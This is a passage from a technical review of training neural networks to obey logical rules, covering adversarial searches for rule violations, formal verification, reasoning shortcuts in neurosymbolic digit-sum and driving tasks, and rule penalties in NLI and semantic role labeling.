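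The regions around training points make up a tiny part of the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and a box that lets each pixel vary by 0.3 in either direction contains at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, or about one part in 10¹⁷⁴. The boxes around all 60,000 training images together cover less than one part in 10¹⁶⁹. Most of the remaining space is visual noise that nobody needs a rule for, but it also includes nearly all the digits that other people might write. Moving a pen stroke by a few pixels changes some pixel values by almost 1, which puts the new image outside the box around the original. Training on these regions therefore protects against small disturbances but not directly against new handwriting.

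### Sentences that break a rule

A search through text has to change whole words, since there is no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, developed such a search for natural language inference. They used five rules about sentences a, b and c:

- Every sentence entails itself.
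- If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a.
- If a entails b, then b does not contradict a.
- If a is neutral toward b, then b does not contradict a.
- If a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c.

The third and fourth rules together are equivalent to the second, because every pair of sentences has exactly one of the three labels. The penalty is the Łukasiewicz penalty from the earlier section, max(0, p − q), where p is the probability of the rule's condition and q is the probability of its conclusion.

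The search starts with sentences from the training data or from a language model. It then replaces a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence to find the edits that increase the penalty most. It discards candidates to which the language model assigns too low a probability, since a rule violation on gibberish would be of little interest. During training, Minervini and Riedel alternated between generating these sentences and updating the network to reduce the sum of the label loss and the penalty.

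The experiments applied the method to three networks that predate large language models, DAM, ESIM and cBiLSTM. Before the extra training, their predictions were often inconsistent even on SNLI, the dataset they had been trained on. When they classified one sentence as contradicting another, they failed to classify the reversed pair as a contradiction 16.7%, 9.8% and 46.2% of the time, respectively. The extra training sharply reduced the inconsistencies but raised accuracy on the SNLI test set by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

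The improvement was much larger on harder test sets. For each network, Minervini and Riedel picked the SNLI test pairs on which its answers were most inconsistent, added each pair in reverse order, and labeled the reversed pairs by hand. One such pair was "A man in a suit walks through a train station" and "Two boys ride skateboard", which contradict each other in either order. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training on the test sets built from each network's 100 most inconsistent pairs.

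| Pairs chosen for inconsistency in | DAM | ESIM | cBiLSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 47.4% → 83.3% | 72.4% → 89.1% | 56.3% → 85.4% |
| ESIM | 55.7% → 71.4% | 52.1% → 78.1% | 47.9% → 74.0% |
| cBiLSTM | 81.5% → 93.0% | 87.0% → 96.5% | 51.5% → 92.5% |

The figures on the diagonal exaggerate the benefit because Minervini and Riedel chose those pairs for being ones the original network did badly on, so almost any other network would do better. The other figures are a fairer test because the choice of pairs did not depend on the network being tested, and they show gains of 9.5 to 29.2 points. Since the labels come from people, the networks can't have achieved this just by predicting fewer contradictions.

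This is good evidence that a rule can carry over to difficult sentence pairs outside the training set. However, the pairs came from the SNLI test set, and almost all of the test concerns one property, the symmetry of contradiction. The search covers sentences within a few edits of familiar ones. It doesn't cover different kinds of text, such as legal documents, or rules that were not in the list.

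### Regions that come from the rule itself

Some rules specify the region of inputs to search. A well-known set of such rules exists for ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One rule requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when another aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than one's own. Because this condition describes the network's inputs, the network can't use the shortcut from the previous section and satisfy the rule by making its condition false. The condition also defines a box in the input space, with limits on distance and speed, that covers every situation to which the rule applies, whether or not there are training examples nearby.

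In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) extended DL2's type of search to boxes like this. "Property-driven training" is their term for training a network on a logical specification as well as on data. They tested the method on a small network that steers a gliding drone along a straight line, because the ACAS Xu training data isn't public. The network receives six measurements, such as speed and pitch angle, and shifts the drone's center of mass.

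Each rule was checked at random points in the relevant regions and at points found by a search for violations. The last column gives the error of the network trained with DL2 divided by the error of the network trained without any rule.

| Rule | No rule, random points | No rule, search | DL2, search | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far above the line: pitch down | 96.9% | 34.4% | 98.4% | 1.8× |
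| Close to the line at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 23.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 2.9× |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 0% | 95.3% | 3.4× |
| Close to the line: change the output only gradually | 57.8% | 0% | 71.9% | 5.1× |

Random tests can be misleading, as the first row shows. The network without rules obeyed the first rule at almost every random point, but the search found violations in about two thirds of the regions. With DL2, the network obeyed all four rules at every random point, but the search still found violations of the last rule in 28% of the regions. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test set had only 64 points.

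An experiment on MNIST gave similar results. The rule was that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 should change no output by more than 0.05. The network trained without the rule passed 85.6% of random tests but only 0.5% of searches for violations. Training with DL2 raised the pass rate on searches to 92.4% and lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%.

In principle, a box can cover every input a rule applies to, but many conditions don't have that shape. "Above the line" relates the drone's height to its horizontal position, while a box can only limit each separately. Flinkow and colleagues therefore used boxes tied to individual data points for the drone, which lost much of the extra reach beyond those points. A search through a box can also miss violations, especially in a large box with many dimensions.

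### How much a failed search proves

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a rule holds at every point of a region or to find a point where it fails, so it can settle whether a search missed a violation. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks with several differentiable logics, attacked them with a gradient search, and then ran a verifier on a random subset of the test inputs, allowing 30 seconds for each. The table shows averages over five runs. Where the percentages for "proved" and "undecided" don't add up to 100, the verifier found a violation in the rest.

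| Rule and logic | Accuracy | Survived the search | Proved | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, correct class's raw score above a threshold: DL2 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| The same rule: QLL | 97.5% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, correct class scores highest: Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The same rule: DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| The same rule: QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
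| Fashion-MNIST, no confusing clothing with footwear: DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| The same rule: QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

In the first row, the search found no violations, but the verifier found them around nearly half of the images. The gap was even larger for the network trained with Gödel logic, where the search found no violation around 94.7% of images but the verifier found one around almost every image it checked. Results like the 99% satisfaction rates in the DL2 paper, which rest on searches alone, may therefore be far too high.

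The search probably failed because its loss gave it no gradient where it started. Fischer and colleagues had searched with the loss for the negated rule, which is positive wherever the rule holds. Flinkow and colleagues instead tried to increase the rule's own loss. Under DL2 and the fuzzy logics, that loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow toward a nearby violation. This affects training as well as testing, because training then seldom includes the violations it is supposed to correct.

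Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues propose, gives satisfied rules negative values that keep falling as the safety margin grows. It replaces "and" with a smooth version of the maximum:

a and b = (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

Here a and b are the losses of the two parts, and p controls how close the result is to the true maximum. These experiments used p = 5. The slope is never zero, so a search can move from a point that satisfies the rule toward one that breaks it. A logic for signals, which like QLL allows negative values, did exactly as well as QLL on the raw-score rule, which contains no "and" or "or". This suggests that the range of values accounts for much of the benefit.

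The improvement has limits. The 46.0% for the second MNIST rule has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across runs. A network can satisfy the raw-score rule by raising all its raw scores together, which is the loophole described earlier. A fourth task was to recognize which faces of a die are visible, with a rule against predicting two opposite faces together. The verifier could prove this rule for only 14.7% of images with QLL, compared with 6.2% for a network trained without any rule and 3.2% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations and note that the networks and datasets are small. The proofs also cover only inputs that differ from a test image by at most 0.2 in each pixel.

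Soft logical penalties have no theorem that connects a low loss with obedience to the rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls the missing property soundness, meaning that a network with a low enough loss must satisfy the specification. For now, developers who want a guarantee have to run a verifier after training or use a different training method, such as interval bound propagation, which passes a whole box of inputs through the network and trains on the worst outputs that the box could produce. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes turning a specification into a loss as the weakest form of property-based training. It adds that methods with stronger guarantees, including interval bound propagation, usually work for a narrower range of properties.

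## Rules over hidden concepts: right answers from wrong meanings

A verifier can prove that a network's outputs obey a rule, but not that the outputs mean what their names suggest. For the shark rule, people can label the photographs that show sharks. In many neurosymbolic systems, nobody labels the things that the rule mentions. These systems work in three steps:

1. A neural network reads concepts from an input, such as the digits in two images.
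2. A fixed rule derives a label from the concepts, such as the sum of the digits.
3. Training compares this label with the correct one and adjusts the network.

The network gets no direct information about which images show a 3 and which show a 4, so it may learn the wrong meanings and still get every label right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Takemura and Inoue distinguish it from satisfying a rule trivially, for instance by making its condition false.

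### Two readings of the same sums

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained networks on only three sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Each network reads every image separately and can label it as any digit from 0 to 9. To get all three sums right, it must read the 0 as either 0 or 1, and that choice determines how it reads the 1, 2 and 3.

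| Image | Correct reading | Wrong reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The wrong reading mislabels all four digits but still gives the right answer for all three training sums. It gives wrong answers for some new sums, but not all.

| Pair | Correct sum | Sum with the wrong reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 (training) | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 and 2 (training) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
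| 1 and 3 (training) | 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 2 and 3 (new) | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 1 and 2 (new) | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0 and 3 (new) | 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The wrong reading makes 0 and 3 too high by one and makes 1 and 2 too low by one. The errors cancel whenever a pair has one digit from each group, as 8 of the 16 possible ordered pairs do.

In the experiment, a network trained with semantic loss had an F1 of 99.5 (out of 100) on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks also scored 0.0 on the digits, but they did worse on the sums, at 68.1 and 67.4.

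### Shortcuts minimize the training loss

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a case where the network's distribution over concepts gives the training labels the highest likelihood any available model can, but differs from the true distribution. Longer training can't remove a shortcut, because the loss is already at its minimum.

Their main result assumes that each input has definite true concepts and that each combination of concepts leads to exactly one label. Let g be the true concepts of an input, β(g) the label that the rule derives from them, and α(g) the concepts that the network reports. A network that always reports one definite combination minimizes the training loss exactly when

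β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The correct map, α(g) = g, always meets this condition, and any other map that meets it is a shortcut. The condition compares only labels, so shortcuts can exist even if the rule is correct, the labels contain no errors and the dataset is infinitely large. A larger penalty weight λ doesn't remove them either, because their penalty is already zero.

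### What the number of shortcuts depends on

The number of these definite shortcuts is the number of maps that meet the condition, minus one for the correct map. It depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, and the maps the network's architecture can represent. Changing the training loss can also exclude some maps.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of reasoning shortcuts, illustrates the effect of the rule with two concepts that are each 0 or 1. If the label is twice the first concept plus the second, each of the four combinations has a different label, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is "the first or the second", three combinations share a label, and the network can confuse them and still get the label right. In general, when M combinations share a label, the network can map each of them to any of the M, which multiplies the number of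 maps by M^M.

Marconato and colleagues also studied a task with three bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Each label matches four of the eight possible combinations of bits. The table shows what their formulas give for a training set that contains all eight.

| What the developer adds | Maps that minimize the loss |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| concept labels for one combination per label | 4³ × 4³ = 4,096 |
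| a penalty for reporting the same concepts for different inputs | 4! × 4! = 576 |
| both | 3! × 3! = 36 |
| an architecture that reads each bit separately with the same function | 1 |

In the last row, the combination 0, 0, 0 forces the network to read 0 as 0, and then 0, 0, 1 forces it to read 1 as 1. With only two bits, the network could still use one shortcut, swapping 0s and 1s, which van Krieken and colleagues studied.

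The architecture matters even more in digit addition. If all 100 pairs of digits appear in training and one network reads both images together, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps minimize the loss. If one network reads each image separately, only the correct map minimizes it, because two 4s add up to 8 only if the network reads a 4 as 4.

To test this, Marconato and colleagues trained networks until they had 30 with nearly optimal likelihood for each method. On the three-bit task, every network that read the bits together learned a shortcut. On addition, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for semantic loss and 100% for logic tensor networks. None of the networks that read the inputs separately learned a shortcut on either task.

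The survey also describes a guarantee for finite data. It applies when the same function maps each of k images to a concept, and k copies of one concept never lead to the same label as k copies of another. The concept error is then at most on the order of the label error to the power 1/k. Roughly, if a network classifies a 4 as a 7 with probability ε, it classifies a pair of 4s as a pair of 7s with probability ε² and gets the sum wrong. The label error therefore can't be much smaller than ε², so if 1% of sums are wrong, something like 10% of digits could be wrong.

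This argument needs pairs of identical digits in the training data. MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard test for shortcuts, leaves them out. It trains on only eight sums, each in both orders:

- 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8
- 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9

No sum mixes even and odd digits. If the network reads a 4 as 4 + s, the even sums force it to read 0 and 2 too high by s as well, and 6 and 8 too low by s. The shift s can be anything from 0 to 5. The odd digits have a shift t with the same range, where 1 and 3 are too high and 5, 7 and 9 are too low. So 36 readings fit all the training sums. (Marconato and colleagues give the number as 49, but the sums they list allow only 36.)

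If neither shift is zero, the network misreads every digit. It still gets all 16 training pairs right, but only 24 of the 100 possible pairs, or 50 if the two shifts are equal.

For larger tasks, the program countrss estimates the number of shortcuts with an approximate model counter. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* provides a procedure that checks whether any exist. A developer can use either before training a network. A raw count can overstate the variety of failures, so *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) treats two shortcuts as the same failure if they differ only by a symmetry of the rules.

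### Penalties and built-in rules

The three methods in these experiments use the rule in different ways. DeepProbLog derives the label from the concepts by logic, both in training and in use, so it never gives a label that its concepts rule out. Logic tensor networks train with a fuzzy version of the rule and then choose the label that satisfies it best. In Marconato and colleagues' version of semantic loss, a separate neural layer predicts the label, and the rule appears only during training, as the penalty

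−log(probability that the reported concepts lead to the correct label)

When each combination of concepts has one label, DeepProbLog minimizes the same quantity as its main loss.

All three methods therefore have the same definite shortcuts. If a network outputs one combination with certainty and it leads to the correct label, the semantic loss is 0, and DeepProbLog's likelihood and the fuzzy truth value are both 1. The methods can differ when a network divides its probability among several combinations. With semantic loss and DeepProbLog, any mixture of optimal maps is also optimal, although a network with independent outputs can't represent every mixture. The survey includes a theorem that if there are no definite shortcuts, every optimum has the correct concepts for semantic loss, DeepProbLog, and logic tensor networks with suitable operators.

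Replacing a soft penalty with a built-in rule doesn't solve the problem. DeepProbLog's labels always follow from its concepts, so they satisfy the rule 100% of the time, whether or not the concepts are right. Semantic loss has another weakness on shifted data. For a new pair of digits, nothing forces the label layer to agree with the digits the network predicts, so even a network that reads every digit correctly could give the wrong sum.

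### Labels and concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd

Marconato and colleagues trained all three methods on MNIST-EvenOdd, using the same function to read each image. Each table cell gives the test F1 for the sums, then for the digits. "Reconstruction" and "entropy" are extra loss terms explained below. The concept labels cover only the 4s and 9s.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
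| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

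Without any remedy, the networks misread nearly every digit. For semantic loss, F1 for the sums stayed between 99.3 and 99.5 while F1 for the digits ranged from 0.1 to 61.5, so accuracy on the sums is almost no evidence of accuracy on the digits.

Without a remedy, the DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks that did best on the sums used only three different digits. Only two of the 36 readings do this, one using 2, 4 and 6 and the other using 3, 5 and 7. With either reading, a network that derives its answers from the rule would get only 24 of the 100 possible pairs right.

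### Red lights and pedestrians

The same ambiguity can arise in driving. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and training supplies only the correct action. A network can report "red light" whenever it sees either, and the car will still stop every time. But if a developer reuses these concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when the network reports a pedestrian as a red light. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that a correct answer doesn't establish that a system interpreted its symbols as the user intended.

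Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with labels for four actions, such as stopping and turning left. The rules connect the actions to 21 concepts, including red lights, pedestrians and clear roads. If every combination of concepts occurred in the data, about 10⁹⁰³ maps would minimize the loss.

| Training | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
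| action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| action labels and entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| action labels, concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A developer who chose among these networks by their action scores would pick one of the two with the worst concept scores. These networks don't strictly meet the definition of a shortcut, because their F1 for actions is only about 71. Difficult images may explain some of their concept errors, but not the whole gap, because networks trained with concept labels reached an F1 of about 60 for concepts on the same images. For some actions, the network trained without concept labels also predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene, much like the digit readers that used only three digits.

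Wrong meanings can also accumulate in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. In the survey's example, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights next learns that cars must stop at stop signs. It may classify the signs as red lights too, since that gives the right action. The survey reports that neurosymbolic models struggled in continual learning experiments because of such shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe an earlier remedy that combines concept labels with rehearsal, which keeps the concepts from changing as the model learns new tasks. Rehearsal alone would preserve wrong meanings too, so the labels have to correct the concepts first.

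Swapping two concepts can be harmless until the task changes. The survey describes a reinforcement learning agent that had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent could swap the two concepts without losing reward, but the swap could cause errors if another task reused those concepts.

### Labeling concepts and adding tasks

According to the survey, revised in August 2026, no single remedy works best for every task, and the most effective ones require extra labels.

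The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. With concept labels for every combination, only the correct map minimizes the loss, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. An architecture that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a 4 in one pair applies to every other pair. Large pretrained models could supply the labels cheaply, but according to the survey, they misidentify even some basic concepts.

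On MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for the 4s and 9s should in theory be enough to rule out the shortcuts, because they set both shifts to zero. But DeepProbLog's F1 for the digits stayed at 0.1, and it misread even the 4s and 9s. Its sums were also well short of perfect, so training had evidently stalled before reaching the one remaining optimum. The network trained with semantic loss learned the 4s and 9s but misread most other digits, probably because its separate label layer could produce the right sums anyway. Counting shortcuts is therefore not enough to predict whether training will succeed, since gradient descent may not find the correct solution even when it is the only optimum.

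Training on a second task with the same concepts can also remove shortcuts. In the example with three sums, Marconato and colleagues added a second task, predicting the products of the same pairs. The wrong reading treats the images of 0 and 2 as two 1s, so it gives a product of 1 instead of 0 and no longer fits.

| F1 for the digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
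| sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The products alone don't determine how to read a 2, because it appears only with a 0 in training. The networks trained with semantic loss and logic tensor networks never read it correctly.

A second task requires its own labels and may not remove every shortcut. For example, a model trained on the sums and products of the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither swap changes the sum or the product. The survey's statement that the two tasks together leave only the correct reading is therefore not quite right. A third task, deciding which digit is larger, would exclude those swaps.

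Developers can sometimes add rules instead of tasks. For example, a rule that red and green lights are never on together helps to separate red lights from pedestrians if some images show a pedestrian and a green light. This isn't possible for addition, where the rule is already complete. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses knowledge about how concepts relate to add a soft preference during training. In its experiments, this helped only when the knowledge resolved an ambiguity left by the labels.

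### Remedies without concept labels

A reconstruction term requires a second network to rebuild the input from the reported concepts and a description of its style. This penalizes a network that reads a 2 and an 8 as the same digit, because the reported digit doesn't determine which one to draw, but it doesn't penalize a consistent swap. On MNIST-EvenOdd, only two of the 36 readings give every digit a different value: the correct one and one that exchanges the even and odd digits (both shifts are 5). Reconstruction should remove 34 of the 35 shortcuts, but in the experiment it left F1 for the digits near zero and made the sums worse for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks. The term also adds a network to train, and rebuilding a street scene is much harder than rebuilding a digit.

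An entropy term rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often across many inputs. It takes little compute and discourages solutions that use only three digits, but it still allows the network to swap even and odd digits, since that solution uses all ten. Labels for the 4s and 9s rule out the swap. This probably explains why the two remedies worked so well together for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks when neither was enough alone. The entropy term also has no formal guarantee, and it can conflict with the data when some concepts are rare.

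Li and colleagues' method for preventing a network from denying a rule's condition has a similar limitation. Marconato and colleagues argue that it spreads probability over all the concepts that satisfy the rule, including those with unintended meanings, so it doesn't directly address reasoning shortcuts.

Another approach, called bears, leaves the shortcuts in place but makes them visible. It trains an ensemble of networks, with a loss term that pushes each toward a different shortcut, and averages their concept predictions. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. The average is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, which all the networks predict the same way. According to the survey, five to ten networks are enough in practice. Annotators can then label the most uncertain concepts first, which takes fewer labels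 than choosing by the uncertainty of a single network. The ensemble's main drawback is the additional training, and its concepts remain wrong until someone supplies those labels.

### Prototypes

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used a few labeled examples to anchor each concept throughout training. Their network turns each image into a vector, and a concept's prototype is the average vector of its labeled examples. For a new image, the probability of each concept is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the image's vector to that concept's prototype. The rule still supplies most of the training signal, but the labeled examples keep the network using "4" for images that resemble a labeled 4.

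This nearly eliminated the problem on MNIST-EvenOdd with ten labeled images, one per digit. The table gives F1 for the digits. In the middle row, the networks first trained on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies of them.

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no concept labels | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| pretraining on the labeled images | 55 | 42 | 39 |
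| prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The comparison with pretraining suggests that how a network uses the labels matters as much as having them. But on Kand-Logic, a task about colored shapes, pretraining was almost as good as prototypes. DeepProbLog's F1 for the concepts was 91 with pretraining, 94 with prototypes and 25 with neither. The 94 fell to 65 when one concept had no labeled examples, and to 42 when two had none.

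Andolfi and Giunchiglia also proved that labeling one example per concept can leave as few shortcuts as labeling every example. The proof assumes that each concept's images form a separate cluster in the network's vector space. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) relies on the same idea. For example, if two digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, nine ordered pairs give that sum, but only one matches the labeled images.

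Street scenes are a harder case. On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labeled the concepts in 126 frames, and F1 for the concepts rose from 8 to 16. The standard deviations across runs were 13 and 15, so the improvement is uncertain. The baseline of 8 is far below Marconato and colleagues' 39.4, probably because the papers calculate F1 differently. Prototypes also reduced the share of concept combinations that the network never produced from 82% to 35%. A pedestrian or a red light fills only a small part of a frame, so frames that share a concept may not look alike enough to form the clusters that the method requires.

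## Evidence from structured prediction in language tasks

Language researchers have tested rule penalties on structured prediction tasks, in which a model must produce several linked labels and only some combinations are possible. In these tasks, people have labeled everything the rules mention, so a network that misreads a label loses accuracy.

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In natural language inference, the rules connect the labels of different sentence pairs. The main rules are that contradiction is symmetric (if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A) and entailment is transitive (if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C). In semantic role labeling, where a model works out who did what to whom, the rules connect labels within a sentence. For example, a verb can have at most one of each role. In "The museum lent the school a telescope", the verb has one lender ("the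 museum"), one borrower ("the school") and one thing lent ("a telescope").

The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly used BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current language models.

### Symmetry and transitivity

The first section described how often an ordinary BERT model broke these rules. Li and colleagues (2019) then trained the model with penalties from product logic, using residual implication and taking logarithms. If c₁ is the probability that A contradicts B and c₂ the probability that B contradicts A, the symmetry penalty is

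|log c₁ − log c₂|

The symmetry penalty is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of contradiction that the model assigns to a pair of sentences in its two orders. It is log 3, or 1.10, when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and also when they are 0.03 and 0.01, so it affects even pairs that the model would never call a contradiction. Early in training, it was above zero for more than 97% of pairs. For the transitivity rule, under which two entailments imply a third, the penalty is max(0, log e₁ + log e₂ − log e₃), where e₁ and e₂ are the probabilities of the two entailments in the condition and e₃ is the probability of the one in the conclusion. Only 7% to 12% of triples incurred any transitivity penalty, because few triples meet both parts of the condition.

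Li and colleagues computed the penalties on three sets of sentences, none of which needed new labels:

- mirrored pairs, which are the labeled training pairs in reverse order
- 100,000 pairs of image captions on the same topic, in both orders
- 100,000 triples of such captions

They measured violations on a separate set of captions. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The column for contradictions in both directions follows from the two columns before it.

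| Labels used | Penalties on | Symmetry broken, all pairs | Symmetry broken, pairs with a predicted contradiction | Contradiction in both directions | Accuracy on SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | nothing | 19.3 | 59.7 | 13 | 90.3 |
| all | mirrored pairs | 6.2 | 28.1 | 16 | 90.3 |
| all | mirrored and caption pairs | 1.4 | 26.8 | 4 | 90.5 |
| all | all three sets | 1.1 | 25.5 | 3 | 90.2 |
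| 1% | nothing | 32.4 | 75.0 | 11 | 80.3 |
| 1% | all three sets | 7.8 | 34.0 | 15 | 80.6 |

With all the labels and all the penalties, the overall violation rate fell from 19.3% to 1.1%. But when the network predicted a contradiction in at least one direction, it still broke the rule about a quarter of the time.

If a network predicts contradiction for only one order of a sentence pair, it can remove the inconsistency by predicting contradiction for both orders or for neither. With penalties on mirrored pairs, the network did some of each, and the share of all pairs with contradiction predicted in both orders rose from 13% to 16%. Adding caption pairs barely changed the conditional rate, but that share fell to 4% because the network had mostly stopped predicting contradictions between captions. The difference is probably due to the labels. Each mirrored pair reverses a labeled pair, and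 if that label is "contradiction", the label loss keeps one probability high, so the penalty has to raise the other. Caption pairs have no labels, so nothing prevents both probabilities from falling.

The network may have been right to predict fewer contradictions on these caption pairs. Li and colleagues expected most randomly matched captions to be neutral, but nobody labeled them. The network's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI, where the three labels are balanced, hardly changed, so it did not stop predicting contradictions in general. It may have learned that caption pairs like these are usually neutral, a surface pattern that correlates with obeying the rule. Li and colleagues also report that without any labels, the penalties can push every prediction toward "neutral".

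The transitivity results show the same tendency. The table gives conditional violation rates for one run with all the labels.

| Rule | No penalty | All three sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A entails B, B entails C → A entails C | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| A entails B, B contradicts C → A contradicts C | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| A is neutral to B, B entails C → A does not contradict C | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| A is neutral to B, B contradicts C → A does not entail C | 9.3% | 4.8% |

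The penalties substantially improved compliance with the last two rules, whose conclusions are satisfied by the answer "neutral". They did very little for the first two, which require the network to predict entailment or contradiction. The overall violation rate for the second rule still fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, because its condition was met about one eighth as often.

It is hard to tell how the effect depends on the amount of labeled data, because the penalty weight for caption pairs changed with it. Li and colleagues chose the weights by accuracy on development data, which gave 0.1 with all the labels and 0.00001 with 1% of them. The smaller weight may be why two-sided contradictions rose in the last row of the first table. Without penalties, more labels made the network more symmetric but no more transitive. Its conditional violation rate for transitivity was 12.8% with 1% of the labels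 and 15.2% with all of them.

The network trained with penalties only on mirrored pairs provides a modest test of generalization. It received no penalties on captions and none for transitivity. On captions, its conditional violation rate was 28.1% for symmetry, down from 59.7% without penalties, and 11.6% for transitivity, down from 15.2%. The captions resemble the sentences in SNLI, so the shift in data was mild.

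### Semantic roles in newswire and other genres

Role labeling offers a clearer change of data. Its standard training set comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, and researchers test on both that newspaper and the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts from other genres. Li, Palmer and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling*, trained RoBERTa with penalties for three rules:

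- A verb has at most one phrase in each core role, such as the lender or the thing lent.
- Phrases that belong to different verbs may nest but may not partly overlap.
- A verb takes only the core roles that PropBank, a dictionary of verb senses, lists for it.

For the first rule, suppose the network gives one word a probability a of starting a phrase in some role, and b is the highest such probability among the other words. The penalty for the first word is max(0, log a − log(1 − b)), which is positive only if a + b exceeds 1. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the two words' penalties are log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 and log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. The penalty can only lower the two probabilities, so keeping the correct one high depends on the label loss.

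The network trained on labels alone for 30 passes through the data and then with the penalties for five more. The baseline was trained in the same two stages without penalties. In the table, each arrow runs from the baseline to the network with all three penalties.

| Test text | Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Verbs with a duplicated core role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newswire | all | 87.75 → 88.05 | 87.94 → 88.00 | 87.85 → 88.03 | 1.71% → 0.85% |
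| Brown | all | 79.38 → 80.04 | 77.92 → 79.56 | 78.64 → 79.80 | 3.36% → 1.24% |
| Newswire | 3% | 70.48 → 72.60 | 74.96 → 74.13 | 72.65 → 73.36 | 13.35% → 7.46% |
| Brown | 3% | 62.16 → 64.31 | 66.93 → 65.64 | 64.45 → 64.97 | 12.94% → 5.47% |

(The paper prints a recall of 78.92 for the Brown baseline trained on all the data, but only 77.92 fits the F1 beside it.)

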